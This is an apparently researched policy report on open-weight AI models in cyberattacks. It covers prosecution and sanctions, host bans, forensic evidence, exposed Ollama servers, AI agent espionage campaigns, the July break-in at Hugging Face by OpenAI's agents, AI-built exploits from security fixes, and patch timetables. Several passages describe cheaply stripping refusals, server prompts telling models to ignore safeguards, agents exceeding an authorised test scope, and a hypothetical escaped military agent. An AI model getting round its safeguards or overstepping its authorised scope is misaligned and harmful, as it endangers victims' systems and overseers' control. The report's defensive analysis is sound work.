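Once a criminal runs the model on their own hardware, the download site and cloud company can no longer shut it down. A server with eight H100s costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a successful ransomware gang can afford. A workstation with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory could also hold the model's 4-bit weights, but would produce answers much more slowly. GLM-5.3-Flash needs less hardware than either and can still build exploits.

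The chip-level controls that Gomes discusses would do little to stop this criminal. A location lock could make a smuggled server useless, but it would not affect someone who bought the server legally and attacks from home. A chip would have to recognise a particular model to block it, and users can make that harder by changing the weights slightly or compressing them. Chips that run only approved models would avoid that problem, but they would let a chipmaker or government decide which models anyone may run. Chip-level controls look much more useful against large, unauthorised training runs than against a hacker with one server.

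The law on computer misuse still applies wherever the model runs. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation, or to try to, whether a person or a model writes the commands. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to obtain a program for use in an attack, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A British prosecutor with evidence of intent could therefore charge the criminal before any attack. It would be harder to convict the volunteer who uploaded the stripped model, because the model has many lawful uses, unless the volunteer had advertised it as a hacking tool.

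The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". Punishing attacks leaves researchers alone and does not require defining a dangerous model. But punishment comes only after the victim has been harmed, and the police must first identify and reach the attacker, who may live in a country that will not extradite its hackers.

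Offences that depend on intent are poorly suited to cases where an agent exceeds its task. If an agent on an authorised test enters a stranger's network, its operator may not have intended any unauthorised access. A civil claim for negligence fits better, and a court could ask whether the operator had limited the agent's network access and credentials.

Victims could also try to sue the developer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but not for the negligent design of software. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The developer of an open-weight model could argue that someone else removed the model's refusals and a third person launched the attack. That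 defence would be weak if the developer knew that anyone could remove the refusals for a few thousand dollars and had never tested the model without them. Even a victim who won in court would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company with no American assets.

Sanctions reach some attackers whom the police cannot arrest. The US Treasury can freeze a foreign hacker's assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, which makes it harder to rent servers or cash out a ransom. Investigators have to identify the hacker first, and a sanction has no effect on a machine that the hacker already owns.

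### What buyers can refuse

Governments have the most freedom when they are customers. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees recommended in November 2026 that the federal government ban Chinese-developed models from its systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the ban would also cover work on federal contracts. The committees also recommended removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

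Some rules of this kind already apply to DeepSeek. The annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). An order made public in October 2026 bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

These bans protect the buyer from hidden flaws and from depending on a Chinese supplier, but they do not stop a criminal from using the same models to attack the buyer. As an example of the danger, the committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have prevented those break-ins.

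To enforce a ban, an agency also has to know which models its suppliers use. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would have shown at once that Cursor had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. It would be useful whatever country the models came from, because a hospital that learns of a flaw in a model needs to find the products that contain it. The ban would still have to define when a modified Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. An American company may retrain one so heavily that little of its original behaviour remains, but a hidden backdoor might survive the retraining.

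The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the milder step of requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the aim as discouraging use of the models without new restrictions. A public notice might embarrass a company, but it would help a security team less than a bill of materials listing model versions and hashes.

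Companies have strong reasons to keep using these models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren also reports that 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures leave out models that companies run on their own machines. Political pressure has still had some effect. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

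### Banning hosts and sanctioning developers

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered two tougher measures. According to Sharma, these were adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts what companies may export to them, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened to sanction companies that had copied American models through distillation. Just Security describes an earlier bill by Hawley that would have banned imports of all Chinese models. By November, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI developer for its open models, according to Hindustan Times.

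Being on the Entity List did not stop Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, from publishing GLM-5.3. The listing can make it harder for a developer to get chips and American software, but it does not bar the developer from publishing a file or Americans from downloading it. Blocking sanctions would go further by making it illegal for Americans to deal with the company. They would mainly hurt its paid services, and Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing has warned it would retaliate.

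A hosting ban would make American sites and sellers drop the models, and most American companies would then stop using them. Criminals could still get the files from Chinese sites or directly from other people. The files' size would not stop them, because a home connection of one gigabit per second can download a 377-gigabyte file in under an hour. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company that already runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a modified version that someone hosts in Europe. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every limit Congress has enacted works through government purchasing.

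Smaller models would be the hardest to suppress. At 4 bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model like the one Alibaba released with Qwen4-Max takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick and a good gaming graphics card. It is less capable than Qwen4-Max, but small models keep improving. A ban that worked only against data-centre models would therefore cover less of the danger each year.

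A hosting ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey the law. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face both use the July break-in to criticise the guardrails on closed models. Delangue's business depends on open models, but a ban would still have made it harder for Hugging Face's staff to get the model they turned to, GLM-5.2.

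Supporters of a ban have a stronger argument about dependence. A company can use a downloaded model for years, but Sharma argues that the company comes to depend on its supplier for the next release, much as countries came to depend on Huawei for telephone equipment. Beijing's draft export rules have made that risk more concrete. A ban would address it by forcing American companies to switch now, before a good replacement exists.

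Several proposals try to supply a replacement first. The House committees want a national programme that gives American open-weight developers public computing power. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from some antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, provided they regularly release capable open models that have passed independent risk evaluations.

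An American open model would make buyers less dependent on China, but a criminal could remove its refusals and misuse it just as easily as a Chinese one. The independent evaluation in the Manhattan Institute's plan is therefore essential, and it would have to test the model without its refusals. A government worried about hacking should give that result more weight than where the developer is based.

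These objections apply less to a narrower rule for hosts than to a ban. A site could be liable if it kept offering a copy of a highly capable model with its safeguards removed, without identity checks, after a regulator had told it about the file. The burden would be modest, since lawful users could still get the original and vetted researchers could get the copy. The benefit would also be modest, because determined attackers would find the copy elsewhere.

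### When the user is a state

Police and cloud companies have no power over an intelligence agency that runs GLM-5.3 in its own building. Only other states can pressure it, and they have agreed on very little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when a developer should release an advanced model's weights.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools, such as spyware. In 2025 more than 20 states, not including China or Russia, endorsed a voluntary code on how governments should buy, use and oversee these tools. The code could sensibly cover companies that sell AI hacking agents to governments, for instance by having buyers check the seller, require legal authority for each operation and keep logs for an independent overseer. It fits less well when an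 agency downloads free weights and builds the agent itself, because no sale takes place. To cover that case, states would have to apply the same rules to tools they make in-house.

The United States and China have started talking directly about AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Voice of America reported that Bessent described an agreement to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

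The incident channel could be useful soon because it doesn't require either side to reveal its models. Suppose a Chinese military agent escapes from a test and starts attacking an American power company. China could use the channel to quickly identify the agent and explain how to stop it, which could make retaliation less likely. The Americans would have to decide whether to believe the message, since a state caught in a deliberate operation might also claim that its agent had escaped. The channel would work better if both sides agreed in advance what technical evidence to send.

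On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could bring in states that stayed out of the Pall Mall code. Britain has not published a text, and such a diverse group may agree only on general wording. For open weights, the most valuable commitment would be for each government to have its own developers' strongest models independently tested, with the refusals removed, before publication.

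States could check that commitment, because anyone can see what has been published and testers can show what they found. A promise not to possess stripped models would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and find large data centres, but a copy of GLM-5.3 fits on one disk and runs on a server small enough to hide in a cupboard. Agreements on how states use models, such as a promise not to attack hospitals or power grids, fall in between, because victims can see the attack but proving which state launched it may take months.

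## Detecting attacks and patching without provider logs

A criminal or an intelligence agency that runs a model on its own computers sends no prompts to a provider, but it still has to send commands to its victims' machines. Investigators can study those commands and any malware the attacker leaves behind. Sometimes they also find a server the attacker forgot to secure, and occasionally the police seize the attacker's computers.

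| Evidence | What investigators can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's records | Commands, times, stolen accounts and the addresses behind them | Which model chose the commands, and where it ran |
| Malware samples | What the program does and where else it has turned up | The model, unless the program names it or contacts it directly |
| Attacker's exposed server | Prompts, answers, targets and often the model's name | The work of attackers who secure their servers |
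| Seized machine | Weights, logs and modified copies | Anything the owner deleted or encrypted |

The clearest sign of an AI agent in a victim's records is speed. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that a person hacking by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while one AI framework could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Ordinary scripts are also fast, but they follow fixed steps, while an agent tries something else when a step fails. Speed and this ability to adapt look the same in the records whether the model runs on the attacker's server or a provider's.

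Malware samples are even less help in identifying a model. Kaspersky, another security company, investigated a campaign by Chinese-speaking attackers against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the model ran on the attackers' command server. The program they planted on victims' machines only carried out orders, so someone who examined it alone would have found no trace of a model. The victims' records would have looked much the same if the command server had passed its requests to a hosted model.

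Attackers' mistakes have been more informative. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs in which hackers linked to the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Researchers also found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a startup of about ten people that sold hacking tools. The screenshots showed staff asking ChatGPT for help decrypting messages stolen from a think tank. Such evidence comes mostly from careless attackers, and careful ones may be the most likely to run their own models.

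Police could prove private use from a seized computer by comparing the hash of the model file with published hashes and reading whatever logs the software kept. But they would first have to identify the attacker.

### Counting exposed models

Some privately run models are visible from outside because their owners have opened them to the internet, often without meaning to. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for such models for 293 days by looking for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone online use it.

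SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts (machines running Ollama) in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared just once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings. Home internet addresses often change, so the scan may have counted some computers as several hosts.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code or fetch data. At least 201 had standing instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could read the standing instructions for only about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of the instructions they read could enable harmful activity, Newsmax reported.

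These figures are good evidence that attackers could use a lot of other people's computing power without paying for it or opening an account. The only record of their prompts would be on the owner's machine, if the owner kept one. Warning the owners would also be hard, because SentinelOne could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts' networks, depending on the method.

The scan does not show how many people used these hosts for hacking, because it recorded which models were available and not what anyone asked them. It also missed every machine that kept Ollama's default setting, including any that criminals use to run models at home.

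Most of the models were small by current standards. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. SentinelOne published the results in January 2026, months before GLM-5.2 came out. A new scan that counted only hosts able to run a model the size of GLM-5.2 would find far fewer machines but give a better measure of the danger.

### What CrowdStrike found in October

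On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence contractors. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework that gives a model a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents.

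CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a human operator directed the agents in Chinese at decision points. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

The number of successful break-ins is less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to operate inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases.

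The transcripts are strong evidence that a model with published weights can help one operator attack many targets at once, but much weaker evidence about models run on private hardware. DeepSeek sells hosted access to its models as well as publishing their weights, and ARTEX can use any service with an OpenAI-style interface. ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have read the prompts and closed the account.

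Saving money would be a poor reason for the group to run the model itself. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 at the price AISI calculated for DeepSeek's V4-Pro ($1.19 per 100 million tokens). A server able to run a very large model costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Secrecy would be a better reason, and an espionage group may well consider it worth that much.

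Many of the weaknesses the agents exploited were old. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file from 2022 containing keys that the body had probably never replaced. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists CrowdStrike's advice, which includes patching internet-facing equipment and replacing keys, even those in old backups, after any suspected leak. CrowdStrike also recommends monitoring software of the kind it sells. An organisation can do all of this without knowing which model an attacker uses.

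ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, so the framework is as hard to recall as published weights.

### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents they were. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. These agents took hours, instead of the usual days, to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

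The staff had first tried hosted models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked much of it. The staff instead used GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

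Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 of the actions the attacker took from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's account quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It used logs the agent had left on an outside service for running code. An attacker who ran everything on private machines would not have left those logs within the company's reach.

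Even with all this evidence, Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI found suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had obtained. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident. If a criminal had run the agents on private hardware, no provider could have made that connection. Hugging Face could still have fixed the vulnerabilities and replaced its credentials, but it might never have learned who was responsible.

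ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that a provider withholds from the public. Defenders need it before a break-in, because vetting could take longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted less than five days. Providers could vet the security teams of hospitals and power companies in advance, along with the specialist firms that smaller organisations call in an emergency. They could also make it easier to get permission to analyse a recorded attack than to write a new exploit.

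Trusted access does not help with evidence that is too sensitive to send off-site. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test hosted models on real malicious material in advance and to keep a local model ready. A hospital without suitable hardware could rent an eight-chip server that can run GLM-5.2. Three days would cost roughly $1,150 at about $16 an hour, but the evidence would then be on someone else's machine.

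The local model does not have to be the most dangerous one available. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models but was good enough to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Turning fixes into attacks

Publishing a security fix can help attackers before it protects anyone. They can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack people who have not yet received the update. The period when they can do this is called the patch gap. Until recently, the few experts who could turn a fix into an exploit needed weeks to do it, so most users had updated by the time one was ready.

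Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far AI had shortened that work. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. Fixes had taken a median of 19 days to get from Firefox's public code to users. Microsoft does not publish the source code for Windows, but Mythos Preview also built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each.

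Mythos Preview was a restricted model, and the Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's other protections. Epoch AI then tested an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on the whole browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had only the information available when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

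GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing for each version cost about $1,000. No provider's safeguards interfered, though the researchers described the task as a security exercise.

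The $1,000 leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker who spent $100,000 preparing and then attacked 52 weekly releases at $1,000 each would pay about $2,900 per release. A criminal group could afford that only if it had a way to profit from the exploits.

The six successes are also not independent. Attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a fix with the same unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so GLM-5.3 would need another unpublished flaw to attack later versions in the same way. It might find one, but the experiment does not show how often it could.

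Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, though the researchers spent about $100,000 on those too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might have succeeded. But the failure does show that the Firefox results don't automatically apply to every browser.

### Shipping fixes faster

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move them more quickly from test versions to the public release. They also recommend against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.

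Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to publish some fixes at different times, depending on which layer of defence they repair. An attacker who learns how to take over the part of the browser that handles a page would then have fewer clues about how to break out of it. Mozilla also keeps some tests private until users have the fix, because a test written to check a repair can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

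Staggering fixes leaves the delayed flaw open for longer. This makes sense when that flaw is useless on its own, but an attacker may already know about the other flaw needed to exploit it. Keeping fixes private is harder for volunteer projects that discuss all their code in public. It also doesn't protect users between the release of a fix and its installation, when attackers can study the finished program, as the Windows results show.

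If a fix reaches a user G days after it becomes visible and an attacker needs E days to build an exploit, the user is exposed for about

G − E days

If a fix takes 19 days to reach users and an exploit takes two days to build, users are exposed for 17 days. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If every fix went into the next weekly release and users installed it at once, the longest exposure would be five days. To eliminate the exposure, developers would have to get fixes to users within two days, or within 12 hours to beat GLM-5.3's fastest attempt.

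For an organisation, the second part of the gap is often longer. Xiao and colleagues note that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. A hospital could shorten this delay for office computers by restarting browsers every night, but its medical devices may have to wait for the manufacturer's approval or a maintenance date months away. Until then, the hospital can cut those devices off from the internet and limit which other machines may connect to them.

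Attackers already move fast when somebody publishes a working demonstration of a flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) observed for such flaws came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, but it suggests that monthly patching is too slow for those.

### Giving defenders a head start

The capability lag gives defenders a chance to use a closed model before attackers can download an equally capable one. The largest attempt to use this lag so far was Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. On 25 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview at building exploits. The partners therefore had a head start of 140 days.

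By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company gave about 150 more organisations access to the model. Mozilla had used an early version on Firefox and, in a single release, fixed 271 of the flaws it found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 flaws in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

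Repairs elsewhere went much more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws (about 6%) had confirmed fixes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims.

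The complaint about missing details is fair, but "almost none" is too strong. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws, nearly three times the 97, so the 97 cannot include everything partners fixed in their own software. Some open-source maintainers had also had only a few weeks to respond. Still, Anthropic itself says checking, reporting and repairing flaws now limits progress more than finding them does.

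A programme that finds thousands of flaws also leads to thousands of fixes, each of which gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs. Future programmes should therefore use part of the head start to help maintainers write and distribute fixes. A volunteer who receives 20 reports at once may need paid help more than access to a better model.

### A timetable for the next models

The same reasoning gives a rough timetable for an open-weight equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that Astra had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. The model was in use by November. With 1 November as an approximate starting date, a lag of four to seven months would put the equivalent between March and June 2027.

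Suppose a supplier needs 60 days to repair a flaw and a hospital needs another 30 to install the fix.

| Assumed lag | Open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra | Supplier must ship the fix by | Someone must report the flaw by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 March 2027 | 30 January 2027 | 1 December 2026 |
| 7 months | 1 June 2027 | 2 May 2027 | 3 March 2027 |

With the shorter lag, the reporting deadline passed on the day AISI published its result, so the hospital should isolate its most exposed systems now and ask its suppliers for faster repairs. With the longer lag, it has about three months to find flaws and report them.

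These dates are only an extrapolation. AISI measured the lag on older models and easier tests, and open models trailed furthest on whole attacks, which Zero Energy measures. An open model might therefore not match Astra on Zero Energy until after June.

Perhaps nobody will publish such a model. DeepSeek may now withhold the weights of its frontier models, and China's draft export rules could stop some releases. But the lag has been shrinking and could shrink further. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, also beat the range, and counting from its release would make the dates earlier. Defenders should plan around the early date and revise it whenever testers publish results for a new open model.

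### Has the predicted harm arrived?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of a similar model. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that these fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, had reached roughly the same level as Mythos Preview, and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, though with more security incidents.

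A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, including flaws known as PHP2Shell and separate flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. People began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expects an expensive period in which the software industry must change how it works, but still thinks people will muddle through.

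Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step towards harm. Someone who used Epoch AI's Firefox attack would still have to get victims to open the malicious page and then use the stolen files. But GLM-5.3's first month is a poor test of the claim about April. By the time its weights were released, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for 20 weeks, and Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws. If criminals had received Mythos Preview's weights in April, they would have faced software without those fixes. A month is also too short to judge espionage, because victims may not discover a quiet intrusion until much later.

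The October disclosures do not settle the question either, because a disclosure records that someone found a flaw, often a defender who is about to repair it. Glasswing alone would have raised the number of disclosures even if no attacker had used AI. Counts of damaging attacks would be better evidence of harm but are harder to collect.

CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended, which suggests that attacks are increasing. Part of that rise could come from better detection, since investigators now know to look for the recognisable marks ARTEX leaves. TeamT5 found that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine work to AI.

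It is even harder to tell how much of this harm came from open-weight models. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, a closed model, and TeamT5 found another group using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on closed models. TeamT5 could not always identify the model in the attacks it studied, and CrowdStrike could not identify the second model that Vapor Panda used.

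Even when investigators know that an attacker used DeepSeek, its published weights may not be why the attacker chose it. Charles Li of TeamT5 says that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards against hacking. Its low price also attracts them. A closed model with weak safeguards and a low price would attract them for the same reasons. Stronger checks on DeepSeek's hosted service might stop some of these attackers even if the company kept publishing its weights, but others would download the model and continue.

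The most capable open models may also have done little of the damage so far. In August, TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack that used Kimi K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive for most hackers. That was only weeks after the model's release and before GLM-5.3 came out, but it suggests that in the short term, a low price and weak refusals can matter more to attackers than a small lead in ability.

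Investigators could make the causes easier to separate by reporting, for every AI-assisted attack, which model the attacker used, whether a provider hosted it, and how they know. They should also record whether the attacker used a new flaw, a recently patched one, or an old password. If attackers continued with downloaded weights after a provider banned them, that would be direct evidence that open models had taken away the provider's power to stop them.
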